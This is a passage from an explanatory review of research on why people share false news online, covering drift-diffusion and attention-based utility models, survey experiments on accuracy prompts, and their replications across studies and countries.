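Another experiment looked at how anger changes the decision to share. Sixty-three students wrote about a memory that made them extremely angry, then decided how willing they were to share true and false headlines. The researchers analysed their choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "share" or "don't share". How fast useful evidence builds up reflects how well the person can tell the options apart. The distance between the boundaries, usually called the decision threshold, reflects how cautious the person is.

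Anger lowered the threshold but left the ability to tell true from false unchanged. That may sound harmless, but a simple version of the model shows why it isn't. If someone starts midway between the boundaries, and the noise is set to a standard size, then

chance of a wrong decision = 1 / (1 + e^(v × a))

where v is the rate at which evidence builds up and a is the distance between the boundaries. With v = 1 and a = 2, the person goes wrong about 12% of the time. Halve a and the figure rises to 27%, although v hasn't changed. The person is as capable as before but acts on less evidence.

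In a drift-diffusion model, a lower threshold makes people quicker to decide either way, whereas a lower criterion (c) in signal detection makes them more likely to give one particular answer. Haste would increase the sharing of falsehoods most among people who already lean towards sharing them. *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (2024) applied a drift-diffusion model to existing data on online sharing and found that participants had an instinctive inclination to share misleading news.

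The anger results need repeating with larger and more varied samples. Dolan (2026), in *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources*, notes that the research took place entirely in China and measured only willingness to share. The angry memories were also personal, and anger at a flatmate may not have the same effect as outrage at a politician.

Other evidence on emotion and belief is mixed. Pennycook and Rand's review cites work in which telling people to rely on their emotions made them believe more false headlines, but not more true ones. *Negative emotions are linked to higher trust in political statements* (Dolan, 2026) reports a link between anger and greater trust. But according to TUN's *New Study Reframes Role of Emotions in Misinformation Susceptibility*, people who felt angry at false news were more likely to identify it as false. They often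 complained of "nonsense" or "fake news", so spotting the falsehood may have made them angry.

Anger could also lead to sharing without any failure of thought. McLoughlin and Brady (2024) point out that expressing outrage can show loyalty to a group or announce a moral position, even if the story is false. Someone with these aims might not respond to an accuracy prompt. In the supplement to *Moral Deliberation Reduces People’s Intentions to Share Headlines*, Effron, Qiu and Shulman (2026) reanalysed a survey of British social media users, who said they would share political claims 17.5% of the time after identifying them as false. They also found that thinking about the morality of sharing made people less willing to share headlines they recognised as fake.

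### A model of what comes to mind

An accuracy prompt could make people deliberate more, or it could make them focus on accuracy while they deliberate. *Using drift-diffusion models to understand misinformation sharing behavior* (Lin, Bear and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these two tendencies. Anna, for example, could spend ten minutes deciding whether to share the chef story without thinking about accuracy, because she is considering only whether her friends would find it funny.

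In the supplement to their 2021 paper, Pennycook and colleagues present a mathematical model based on this second idea. They start from utility theory, the standard economic account of choice, in which people weigh everything they care about and pick the option they value most. But they assume that people can consider only some of what they care about at once.

The model describes a news story by three numbers between 0 and 1:

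- F is how false it seems.
- P is how well it fits the reader's party loyalties.
- H is how funny it is.

The reader has a weight for each: βF for how much she dislikes sharing falsehoods, and βP and βH for how much she values partisan fit and humour. If she considered everything, the value of sharing the story would be

U = −βF × F + βP × P + βH × H

But only two of the three terms come to mind for any one decision, and the third counts as zero. She shares the story if the two she has in mind add up to more than zero.

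Let p be the probability that accuracy is one of the two things she thinks about. The model's simplifying assumption is that when accuracy comes to mind, it is equally likely to come with party or with humour. So she thinks about accuracy and party with probability p/2, accuracy and humour with probability p/2, and party and humour with probability 1 − p. A prompt raises p but doesn't change the weights, because it reminds her of something she already values without making her value it more.

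### Three readers of one false story

Suppose three Democrats see the chef story, and all of them find it completely false, flattering to their side and very funny, so F = P = H = 1. Each has βF = 1. They differ only in how much they value party and humour:

| What comes to mind | Probability | Anna: βP = 0.8, βH = 0.3 | Clara: βP = 1.2, βH = 0.3 | Leo: βP = 1.2, βH = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and party | p/2 | −0.2, doesn't share | 0.2, shares | 0.2, shares |
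| Accuracy and humour | p/2 | −0.7, doesn't share | −0.7, doesn't share | 0.1, shares |
| Party and humour | 1 − p | 1.1, shares | 1.5, shares | 2.3, shares |
| Overall chance of sharing | | 1 − p | 1 − p/2 | 1 |

Anna shares the story only when accuracy doesn't come to mind. If a prompt raises p, the probability that it does, from 0.4 to 0.6, her chance of sharing falls from 60% to 40%. The inattention-based account describes people like Anna. Leo always shares the story, even when reminded of accuracy, because party and humour both matter more to him than accuracy does.

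Clara is the difficult case because she ranks party above accuracy. When she thinks about both, she knowingly shares the false story. Yet the same prompt lowers her chance of sharing from 80% to 70%. She can hold only two considerations in mind, so thinking about accuracy sometimes keeps her from thinking about party. When she weighs only accuracy and humour, she puts accuracy first and doesn't share the story.

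This matters for interpreting accuracy prompts. Pennycook and colleagues argue that a prompt should have no effect if the preference-based account is right. That prediction holds for Leo, who cares more about both party and humour than about accuracy. But elsewhere in the supplement they define the preference-based account as caring less about accuracy than about *one or more* other things, which also describes Clara. So a successful prompt shows that not everyone is like Leo, but it doesn't show that people value accuracy above party.

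Clara's response also depends on which consideration the prompt displaces. If it made her think about accuracy and party every time, she would share as before. A much stronger intervention could help distinguish the readers. If accuracy always came to mind (p = 1) and was still equally likely to come with party or humour, Anna would never share the story, Clara would share it half the time, and Leo would always share it.

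The simple rule counts falsehood against sharing but gives no credit for truth, so a prompt can also reduce sharing of true stories. Suppose a story is true, flattering and not at all funny (F = 0, P = 1, H = 0). Anna shares it whenever party comes to mind, so her chance of sharing it is 1 − p/2, which falls when a prompt raises p.

### Fitting the model to real headlines

To find out whether typical participants were more like Anna or Clara, Pennycook and colleagues fitted the model to two of their accuracy-prompt experiments, one with 24 headlines and one with 20. They replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a smooth one:

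chance of sharing = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × (U + k)))

U includes only the terms for the two considerations that come to mind, θ sets how sharply the chance of sharing rises with U, and k reflects how willing people are to share in general. The researchers let each pair of considerations have its own probability, instead of assuming that accuracy is paired equally often with party and with humour. They fixed βF at 1, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter, and estimated the other eight parameters separately for each experiment.

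The predictions correlated well with how willing people were, on average, to share each headline (0.86 in the 24-headline experiment and 0.80 in the other), and were typically off by six or seven points on a 100-point scale. In the best-fitting version, participants valued accuracy at least as much as party and cared little about humour, so the average participant was more like Anna than Clara. The low weight on humour also explains why a prompt about humour made little difference in one of the experiments, since reminding people of something they hardly value shouldn't change what they do.

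The case against the preference-based account rests on these estimated weights, which depend on strong assumptions. The researchers held the weights constant between the prompted and unprompted groups, so any effect of the prompt had to count as an effect on attention. To support this assumption, they report that prompted participants didn't rate sharing only accurate news as more important afterwards. But a prompt could briefly make people care more about looking honest to the researchers without changing their answer to such a general question.

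The researchers also tried three other versions of the model. Each had the same number of adjustable values. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is better:

| Version | 24 headlines | 20 headlines |
|---|---|---|
| People consider two things at a time | 0.0036 | 0.0046 |
| People consider one thing at a time | 0.0043 | 0.0056 |
| People consider all three, with more or less attention to each | 0.0039 | 0.0057 |
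| People consider two at a time, and tend to notice what they value | 0.0036 | 0.0046 |

The main model did better than two of its rivals and tied with the third, but the differences are small. In the 24-headline experiment, the typical error is about 6.0 points when the model limits people to considering two things and about 6.2 when it lets them consider all three, which isn't much evidence for a strict limit of two.

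The estimates of attention are even less reliable. In the version that tied with the main model, people who hadn't seen a prompt considered accuracy 7% of the time in one experiment and 61% in the other. The prompt raised those figures by only 2 and 8 percentage points. Some difference is expected because the experiments used different headlines and recruited people in different ways, but with a difference this large, the model can't reliably estimate how often people forget about accuracy.

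Its biggest weakness is its reliance on averages. The participants who decided what to share hadn't rated the headlines for accuracy, partisanship or humour, so the researchers used other people's average ratings. They then estimated one set of weights for a single "representative" person in each experiment. Such a person can hide important differences. If half of a group are like Anna and half are like Leo, their average chance of sharing the chef story is

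½ × (1 − p) + ½ × 1 = 1 − p/2

This is the same as Clara's chance of sharing it. A group of Claras and an even mix of Annas and Leos would respond to a prompt in the same way on average, even though all the Claras rank party above accuracy and only half of the mixed group does. Data on a wider range of headlines could help researchers tell the two groups apart, but only if they allowed for different kinds of people. Ideally they would know how false each story seemed to the person deciding whether to share it, but asking for that rating before the decision works as an accuracy prompt.

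## Experiments comparing what people believe with what they would share

In the first of the six surveys in their 2021 paper, Pennycook and colleagues asked one group what they believed and another what they would share. They used the other five surveys to try to explain the gap between the two groups' answers.

### Truth matters for belief, party for sharing

In August 2019, researchers showed about 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk 36 headlines formatted as social media posts, each with a picture and an opening sentence. Half were true and half false, and half of each kind favoured Democrats and half Republicans. All participants used Facebook or Twitter and had said they would consider sharing political content. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to judge whether the headlines were accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing them.

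The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people said yes to true headlines than to false ones, and how much more often they said yes to headlines that suited their own party than to those that suited the other party.

| Question | Effect of truth | Effect of party |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | 55.9 | 10.1 |
| Would you consider sharing it? | 5.9 | 19.3 |

The regression estimates imply that people rated about 71% of the true headlines and 15% of the false ones as accurate, but would consider sharing about 35% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones.

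One false headline read "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests". Only 15.7% of the Republicans asked about accuracy thought it was accurate, but 51.1% of those asked about sharing would consider sharing it. Even if everyone who believed it would have shared it, about 35% would have considered sharing it without believing it. For all false headlines that suited the participant's party, the figures were 18.2% and 37.4%. Belief could therefore explain at most about half of that sharing (18.2 / 37.4 ≈ 49%).

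This calculation assumes that people deciding whether to share a headline believe it as often as people asked only about its accuracy, but that assumption is doubtful.

The two groups also answered differently worded questions. One group was asked whether a "claim" was accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the other whether they would "consider" sharing a "story". *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* found that this difference affects answers about sharing. But in its three experiments, with 1,656 people in Germany and Britain, participants on average still told true from false better when judging accuracy than when saying what they would share. So the wording probably widened the gap in the American survey without creating it.

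The gap fits the preference-based account, which holds that people knowingly share falsehoods that help their political side. But most participants had said it was important to them to share only accurate news. To check this with a more representative sample, Pennycook and colleagues asked 401 other Americans how much five qualities mattered when they decided what to share. They rated accuracy well above whether the content was interesting, surprising, funny or in line with their politics. If those answers are sincere, something must stop people from acting on them.

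### Rating one headline first

The next three surveys tested whether inattention explained the gap between what people believed and what they would share. In the basic design, some participants first rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline, which the researchers said they were pretesting for future studies. These participants then said how likely they would be to share 20 or 24 political headlines on Facebook, half of them true. A control group went straight to the sharing questions.

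Participants chose one of six answers, from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", which the table scores from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. The figures come from the regression results of Pennycook and colleagues and cover participants who said they would ever share political content. The gap between true and false headlines is called sharing discernment.

| | Study 3 | Study 4 | Study 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
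| Participants analysed | 727 | 780 | 671 |
| Gap without a prompt | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Gap with a prompt | 10.7 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Change for false headlines | −5.5 | −5.8 | −8.2 |
| Change for true headlines | −0.2 | +0.7 | −2.7 |

In all three studies, the accuracy prompt made people less willing to share false headlines. The changes for true headlines were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers report that sharing discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines, was 2.0 times as high with a prompt in Study 3 and 2.4 times as high in Study 4. By the same calculation, it was more than four times as high in Study 5, mainly because the gap without a prompt was so small. The gap grew by about five or six points in each study, a little over a quarter of one step on the answer scale.

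Study 5 also tested whether rating any headline makes people more careful. Some participants rated how funny a headline was instead of how accurate, and they shared much like people who had rated nothing. Another group first said whether they agreed that it is important to share only accurate and unbiased news. Their discernment improved too, but their willingness to share false headlines fell by less, and that fall could have been due to chance.

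The prompt also improved discernment more for headlines that suited people's politics than for headlines that didn't. If participants had knowingly put party above accuracy, the prompt should have done the least to reduce their sharing of false headlines that favored their own side.

When the researchers included people who said they would never share political content, willingness to share false headlines in Study 3 fell by 2.9 points instead of 5.5, although the gap between true and false headlines grew by almost as much. In these three studies, people answered the question about sharing political content after the prompt, which could bias the comparison if the prompt changed their answers. The groups gave similar answers, so this probably didn't happen.

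### A prompt works on stories people already doubt

If an accuracy prompt works by making people consider accuracy, it should have the largest effect on headlines that they would recognise as false.

To test this, Pennycook and colleagues had separate groups of people rate how likely each headline was to be true, then compared its average rating with the change in sharing that the prompt produced. The correlations were 0.71, 0.67 and 0.61 in the three studies. The less believable a headline seemed, the more the prompt discouraged people from sharing it. The question about humour produced no such pattern.

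Those correlations are weaker evidence about the mechanism than they appear, because they partly repeat the main result. Each includes both true and false headlines, and true headlines generally seemed more believable and were already known to be less affected by the prompt. A better test would be whether, among false headlines alone, the prompt had less effect on the more plausible ones, though with only 10 or 12 false headlines per study, the result would be imprecise.

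Still, the explanation implies that a prompt can't stop people from sharing what they sincerely believe. Prompts should therefore work best on crude fabrications, and poorly on well-made falsehoods or misleading stories built from true details.

How much this matters depends on how often people share false news because they believe it. Pennycook and Rand point out that the average rating from even a small group of ordinary people can agree with professional fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings agree with each other. But an average can be accurate even when many individual ratings are wrong, and people decide individually what to share.

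### Dividing false sharing into three parts

The sixth survey tried to measure how much false sharing comes from inattention, confusion and preference. It used the same 24 headlines as Study 3. The control group said only how likely they would be to share each headline. The other group rated each headline's accuracy immediately before saying whether they would share it. The researchers call this "full attention" because everyone in that group had to consider accuracy before reaching the sharing question. The main analysis covered 398 people who would share political content.

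If people share fewer false headlines when they rate accuracy first, researchers attribute the difference to people not having thought about accuracy. They attribute the remaining sharing of false headlines to confusion when people rated the headline as accurate, and to a preference for sharing a falsehood when people rated it as inaccurate.

Let C be the proportion of false headlines that the control group would share, and T the proportion that the full-attention group would share. Let a be the fraction of the full-attention group's false shares that they had rated as accurate. Then:

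inattention = (C − T) / C

confusion = a × T / C

preference = (1 − a) × T / C

The three always add up to 1. Suppose the control group would share 1,000 false headlines. The published percentages mean that a full-attention group of the same size would share about 489:

| | Out of 1,000 false shares | Share of the total | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention: no longer shared | 512 | 51.2% | 38.4% to 62.0% |
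| Confusion: shared and rated accurate | 331 | 33.1% | 25.1% to 42.4% |
| Preference: shared and rated inaccurate | 158 | 15.8% | 11.1% to 21.5% |

(The total comes to 1,001 because of rounding.)

Inattention accounts for the largest part of the sharing of false headlines, though its lead over confusion could be due to chance. Preference clearly accounts for the smallest. But after people had considered accuracy, nearly a third of the false headlines they still shared (158 of 489) were ones they had just called inaccurate. If a platform made everyone think about truth before every post, deliberate sharing of headlines people consider inaccurate would make up much more of the problem that remained.

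The researchers designed the experiment to test whether rating accuracy improved discernment, and they thought of this analysis only after running it. They collected the data in two rounds, which gave very similar percentages when analysed separately, so the split is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. However, the split depends on turning graded answers into yes or no. Someone who moved from "slightly likely" to "slightly unlikely" to share a headline counts as having stopped sharing it, and someone who called it "somewhat accurate" counts as believing it.

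### Attention, or pressure to look honest?

The subtraction also assumes that rating a headline affects sharing only by drawing attention to accuracy. But people who have just told a researcher that a story is false may feel awkward saying they would share it. They might say no to look honest or consistent, even if they would knowingly share the false story on their own social media accounts. The formula would count that answer as evidence of inattention.

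A fairly small amount of such pressure would put preference ahead of inattention. Of the 1,000 false shares, 512 count as inattention and 158 as preference. If 177 of the 512 (about 35%) were really deliberate sharing that people concealed, the two would be equal, at 335 each. People could also hide a preference through their accuracy ratings. They knew that a sharing question would follow each rating, so someone who wanted to share a dubious story could first call it "somewhat accurate" and be counted as confused.

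Nobody seems to have published this objection to the three-way split, and Pennycook and colleagues don't answer it directly. They do discuss a similar worry about the single-headline prompts. They write that participants may understate how much misinformation they would share, but that this should affect the prompted and unprompted groups alike, because the prompt is subtle and has no stated connection with the sharing task. That is a reasonable defence of Studies 3 to 5, and the later Twitter experiment supports it, since the users there didn't know they were being studied. But this defence doesn't cover a design that asks about accuracy immediately before each of 24 consecutive sharing decisions.

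*Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* found that Chinese readers were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged it as true, which suggests that confusion plays some role in sharing. The paper also cautions that judging each claim before answering the sharing question may have made participants more attentive to accuracy.

The closest comparison is a study in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023), in which 839 people rated the accuracy of 16 headlines and said which they would share. Half rated the accuracy of all the headlines first, and the other half answered all the sharing questions first. Those who rated accuracy first said they would share 9% of the false headlines, compared with 13% in the other group. For true headlines, the figures were 25% and 27%, a difference that could be due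 to chance.

Sharing of false headlines fell by about 31%, well short of the 51% in the three-way split. People had moved on to other headlines before they decided what to share, which may have weakened the pressure to be consistent or their attention to accuracy. The two studies also used different headlines, which could explain some of the gap. Ceylan and colleagues suggest that rating accuracy may also make people more cautious about sharing in general. If so, some of the fall that the three-way split attributes to inattention would be due to this caution, which would reduce sharing of true stories too.

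Their figures should be read with caution. Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025) found that almost all the study's reported numbers were predictions from a statistical model, that the model hadn't converged on a stable solution, and that nobody had checked the quality of participants' responses. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious many of these problems are. Even with perfect data, their design could not separate the effect of attention from the effect of wanting to look honest.

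Researchers could test for concealment by asking some participants to consider whether each headline is true without recording an answer. These participants would have the same reason to think about accuracy as those who record their ratings, but they would not have told the researchers that any story was false. If they shared many more false headlines than the others, a likely explanation would be that people who record ratings hide their willingness to share stories they have called false.

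### Thinking about sharing makes people worse judges

Epstein and colleagues looked instead at how asking people about sharing affects their judgements of accuracy. Their participants, who all used Twitter or Facebook, saw true and false headlines about politics and COVID-19. Some only judged each headline's accuracy, while others also said whether they would share it, either just before or just after judging its accuracy.

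According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, people were 35% worse at telling true from false when they were asked about sharing before accuracy, and 18% worse when they were asked about sharing immediately after each accuracy judgement. If Anna's truth discernment is 0.5 when she thinks only about accuracy, these losses would reduce it to about 0.33 and 0.41, respectively.

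In *Social media*, a commentary on the experiment, Reyna (2023) explains that asking people about sharing made true headlines seem less accurate to them and false ones more accurate. She stresses that their underlying ability to tell true from false was intact, since people did better on the same headlines when nobody asked about sharing.

She sets out two possible causes. People might adjust their accuracy ratings to seem consistent with their sharing answers, or the thought of sharing might distract them and make their judgements less reliable. The lower discernment alone can't settle which is right, because people's sharing answers have little to do with truth, so adjusting accuracy ratings to match them would also lower discernment. But David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the team has evidence against the consistency explanation and sees "more generalized distraction"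 instead. Reyna also reads the findings as support for distraction.

That evidence doesn't answer the objection about honesty in the three-way split. Epstein and colleagues considered whether people change their stated beliefs to fit what they would share, but the objection is that people change what they say they would share to fit a belief they have just stated. People might find it natural to call a story true after saying they would share it, while offering to share a story they have just called false is closer to admitting they would do something wrong.

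Thinking about accuracy makes people more discerning about what they share, but thinking about sharing makes them less discerning when they judge accuracy. The second effect extends the inattention-based account. Anna may fail to use what she believes about the chef story when she shares it, but she may also form a worse belief about it because she is already thinking about her followers. Pennycook and colleagues leave open what people believe when they aren't considering accuracy. They might have no firm opinion, or they might take a story as true by default.

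It also changes how to read the earlier results. Republicans who considered sharing the caravan story may have believed it at a higher rate than 15.7%, because that figure comes from people who weren't thinking about sharing. Belief could then explain more than half of the false sharing in that survey. In the three-way split, participants answered both questions about every headline, as in the condition where Epstein and colleagues found the 18% loss, so they probably weren't paying full attention to accuracy. They might have recognised that some of the headlines counted as confusion were false if they hadn't also been thinking about sharing.

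### From a survey to a real feed

Nobody in these surveys shared anything, so the answers are a poor guide to how often people share false news. They may be a better guide to which stories people share. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, which asked the same two questions about 30 headlines on the pandemic, defends the method by noting that headlines people say they would share receive more shares on Twitter. That supports using the surveys to compare headlines, but it doesn't show that a prompt which changes survey answers by five points would change real posts by a similar amount.

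Using equal numbers of true and false headlines, balanced by party, makes it easy to measure discernment and to compare Democrats with Republicans, but the sizes of the effects depend on which headlines the researchers pick. More plausible falsehoods would have reduced the 55.9-point effect of truth on accuracy ratings, and less partisan stories would probably have reduced the 19.3-point effect of party on sharing. The contrast between the accuracy and sharing questions is more trustworthy, because the groups asked each question saw the same headlines.

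A balanced set is also a poor guide to the total effect of a prompt. Suppose Anna would share 30% of the false stories she sees, and a prompt lowers that to 24%. In a survey with 50 false headlines out of 100, the prompt would reduce her false shares from 15 to 12. In a feed where only 2 stories in 100 are false, it would reduce them from 0.6 to 0.48 per 100 stories, or about one fewer false share for every 830 stories she sees.

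If the prompt also made her one percentage point less willing to share true stories, a change too small for most of these surveys to detect, she would share about one fewer true story and only 0.12 fewer false ones for every 100 stories in her feed. Her sharing discernment would still improve. Whether the change does more good than harm depends on how much harm a false story does compared with the good of a true one, which a discernment score doesn't measure.

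People's statements about their own values are even weaker evidence. Few people would tell a researcher that they don't mind spreading lies, and their answers may depend on what they have just been doing. In the first survey, people who had just said what they would share rated accuracy as slightly less important than people who had just judged accuracy (3.65 against 3.80 on a five-point scale), although this difference could be due to chance.

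Even a sincere answer about how much someone values accuracy in general doesn't reveal how much approval, amusement or political advantage it would take for them to give it up. Many people would say that health is extremely important when they choose what to eat, and then order chips. Similarly, someone can rank accuracy first and still sacrifice it to share a story that humiliates a president they despise.

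## Replications of accuracy prompts: size, partisanship, duration and setting

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* describes a 2020 experiment in which Americans received the single-headline prompt and then said how likely they would be to share 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. The paper reports that the prompt nearly tripled sharing discernment.

Discernment rose from 0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call even a difference of 0.2 small. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that the prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines. Instead, it made them more willing to share true ones.

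### Testing the COVID-19 result twice

*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated the experiment for a large programme that checks published social science findings. Independent reviewers examined the plan in advance. Some of the original headlines were out of date, so the original team supplied and approved new ones.

The programme tests each finding in up to two stages. Effects are often smaller in replications, so a sample sized to detect the original effect may be too small. The first stage here had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. If that stage didn't detect an effect, the team had to recruit more people until the combined sample had a 90% chance of detecting one half the size of the original.

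The table gives the change in sharing discernment in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Participants | Effect of the prompt | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 701 | 0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | .67 |
| Both stages together | 1,583 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 | .017 |

A researcher who stopped after the first stage would have reported a failure, although the combined result would count as a success. The effect among the 882 people who joined later, calculated from the two rows, was about 2.3 points, roughly five times the effect among the first 701. Chance could easily explain that difference, so estimates of such a small effect can be unstable even with several hundred participants.

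Testing twice also makes a false positive more likely. If the prompt did nothing, the probability of getting p < .05 at one stage or the other would be 8% or 9%, not 5%. The simplest correction is to require p < .025 at each stage. The main result (p = .017) meets that threshold, but the same analysis run with different software (p = .026) and a simpler comparison of participants' average discernment (p = .044) do not. Roozenbeek and colleagues hadn't planned a correction and reported the results without one.

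Prompted participants were about 3 points less willing to share false headlines and 1.5 points less willing to share true ones, though the change for true headlines could be due to chance. The original researchers had predicted this pattern in 2020 but hadn't found it, and it matches the results of their later surveys on political news. The replication therefore supports their theory, but its result differs from the one it was meant to repeat.

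In the replication, discernment was 0.14 with the prompt and 0.10 without it, or 1.4 times as high. In the original, it was 0.14 with the prompt and 0.05 without it, or 2.8 times as high. The ratio was smaller in the replication because the control group scored higher. People may have become warier of false claims about COVID-19 by then, leaving less room for the prompt to improve discernment. The new headlines and different survey panel could also have contributed.

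### Twenty experiments by one team

Pennycook and Rand did an internal meta-analysis of every suitable experiment their group had run on Americans between 2017 and 2020. It covered 20 experiments and 26,863 people.

Without a prompt, average willingness to share false headlines was 34.1 on the same 0–100 scale. Prompts lowered it by 3.4 points, or 10%. Willingness to share true headlines rose by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Sharing discernment rose by 3.8 points, or 72%, from a low base of 5.3.

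An ordinary meta-analysis can mislead because researchers often leave studies with disappointing results unpublished. Pennycook and Rand could include every study in their files that met their criteria, whatever its result, and they analysed them all in the same way. They excluded 12 studies, such as those that used participants from other countries or asked for an accuracy rating before every sharing decision. But a single team chose most of the headlines, wordings and survey panels, so the pooled result can't show how well prompts work when other people use them.

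Prompts had a larger effect on Mechanical Turk than on panels more representative of the American population, where they increased discernment by 3.0 points. Pennycook and Rand think this is partly because Mechanical Turk workers pay more attention. On one of the other panels, prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks. In Roozenbeek and colleagues' replication, by contrast, the effect almost disappeared among those who passed every check. Both findings are uncertain. Roozenbeek and colleagues found no clear difference when they compared attentive and inattentive people directly, and in the meta-analysis the checks came after the prompt, which could have affected who passed them.

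*The Effects of Accuracy Salience and Affective Polarization on Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Byles and colleagues, 2021), by another research group, varied both how hostile people felt towards the other party and whether they saw an accuracy reminder. The reminder improved discernment among people who reported sharing political content, which offers some independent support for accuracy prompts. Changing their hostility had no measurable effect on what they would share. This favours the inattention-based account, although a brief experimental change in hostility may be too weak to show the effects of years of dislike.

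### The first few headlines

Roozenbeek and colleagues were the first to ask whether the effect of a prompt fades as people work through the headlines. Psychologists had found that other kinds of subtle reminder can wear off within seconds. The survey software couldn't export the time since the prompt, so the researchers instead used each headline's position in the random order, from 1 to 30.

Their estimate was that the effect on discernment shrank by 0.066 points with each headline. Since the average effect was 1.5 points, a steady decline at that rate would mean:

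First headline: 1.5 + 14.5 × 0.066 ≈ 2.5 points

Thirtieth headline: 1.5 − 14.5 × 0.066 ≈ 0.5 points

So most of the benefit could be gone after thirty headlines. But the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052), and the analysis was exploratory. The decline may not have been steady, because the researchers found some signs that the prompt worked mainly on the first several headlines.

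Pennycook and Rand had recorded the order of headlines in eight of their experiments, with 10,236 participants. The effect again declined over successive headlines, and the trend again fell just short of significance (p = .062). Prompts improved discernment by 6.5 points for the first four headlines and by 4.5 for the rest, with no sign of further decline. In both datasets, the effect probably drops early and then levels off. How far it drops is unclear, and a survey that takes a few minutes can't show whether any effect remains the next day.

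A drop in the prompt's effect after four headlines would matter on a real feed. If only one story in fifty is false, a user will usually scroll past many others before reaching a false one.

### Which prompt works best

Epstein, Berinsky and colleagues (2021) directly compared several versions of the accuracy prompt in *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*. They surveyed 9,070 American social media users and randomly assigned each to one of eight treatments or a control group.

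Three short treatments each raised sharing discernment by about 3 points, an increase of roughly half. In the first, people rated the accuracy of a single headline, as in the usual prompt. In the second, they were asked how important it was to them to share only accurate news. In the third, they read four tips on spotting false news, from a set Facebook had developed. A longer exercise, in which people rated a series of headlines and learned after each one whether they were right, raised discernment by about 6 points.

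Telling people that most others think accuracy is important did not produce a detectable improvement on its own, even when the message said that both Democrats and Republicans agreed. It may have helped when combined with another treatment. The evidence against these messages is not conclusive. The importance question clearly did better than the control group and the message about both parties didn't, but the difference between those two treatments could be due to chance.

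The researchers argue that if tips do no better than a rating that teaches people nothing, the tips must work mainly by bringing accuracy to mind. This is a sensible inference, but two treatments can have equal effects for different reasons. People might learn a little from the tips but be reminded of accuracy slightly less than they are by the rating.

Pennycook and Rand's meta-analysis also suggests that doing more works better. The figures are again in points:

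| Type of prompt | Change in discernment | Change for false headlines | Change for true headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one headline | +3.4 | −2.7 | +0.9 |
| Rating a headline, repeated or combined with another prompt | +5.4 | −4.8 | +0.8 |
| Prompts with no rating | +3.9 | −3.9 | +0.2 |

None of the changes for true headlines is clearly different from zero. The rows come from partly different experiments, so differences in headlines or participants may explain part of the advantage of combined prompts.

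Besides prompts, ways of reducing misinformation include correcting specific claims and "inoculation", which teaches people about manipulative techniques before they meet them. Van der Linden and colleagues report that inoculation can make people more sceptical of misinformation for at least a week, and for three months or more with brief reminders. No survey experiment has shown a prompt's effect lasting nearly that long. But people have to choose to watch an inoculation video or play an inoculation game, whereas a platform can show a prompt to everyone.

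In one experiment with about 15,000 Facebook Messenger users in Kenya and Nigeria, prompts to consider accuracy reduced people's intentions to share false posts about COVID-19, while warning flags and suggestions of related articles had no effect. This doesn't establish a general ranking of these interventions, because a warning's effect depends on its wording and on how much people trust its source.

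### Beyond the United States

Most of the evidence so far comes from one country. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, recruited 34,286 social media users. Because COVID-19 was news everywhere, they could draw on the same 45 headlines in every country. Each person saw ten true and ten false headlines. One group judged accuracy, and another said what they would share. Two more groups answered the sharing questions, one after an accuracy prompt and the other after a few digital literacy tips.

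Overall, the prompt improved sharing discernment, mainly by making people less willing to share false headlines. It was about twice as effective as the tips, although participants in every country rated the tips as more helpful. Some tips were useless in this setting, such as advice to check a source that the survey didn't show.

The prompt's effect varied a good deal between countries, while the tips' effect didn't vary detectably. Arechar and colleagues suggest explaining the prompt's variation with the inattention-based account, which implies that a prompt should work best where people are good at judging accuracy but don't use that skill when they share. The effect did tend to be larger in countries with a wider gap between people's skill at judging accuracy and their use of it when sharing (a correlation of 0.76).

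That correlation is probably overstated, because the researchers used the unprompted group's sharing discernment to calculate both measures. They subtracted it from truth discernment to get the gap, and from the prompted group's sharing discernment to get the prompt's effect. If the unprompted group in Brazil happened to score too low, Brazil would appear to have both a wide gap and an effective prompt. With about 500 people per group in each country, such errors are not negligible. The comparison between headlines doesn't have this problem, because separate people rated the headlines' accuracy. The correlation there was even higher (0.91), with the prompt reducing sharing more for headlines that seemed less believable.

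Pit (2025), in *Accuracy prompts increase discrimination ability in news sharing*, reanalysed the data using signal detection theory. Here the method measures how well people's sharing, rather than their belief, distinguishes true headlines from false ones. Pit's average estimates imply the following chances that a typical participant would be willing to share a headline that neither fits nor contradicts their attitudes:

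| | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True headline | 63% | 61% |
| False headline | 35% | 29% |

So the prompt seems to have made people somewhat more cautious about everything, as well as more discerning.

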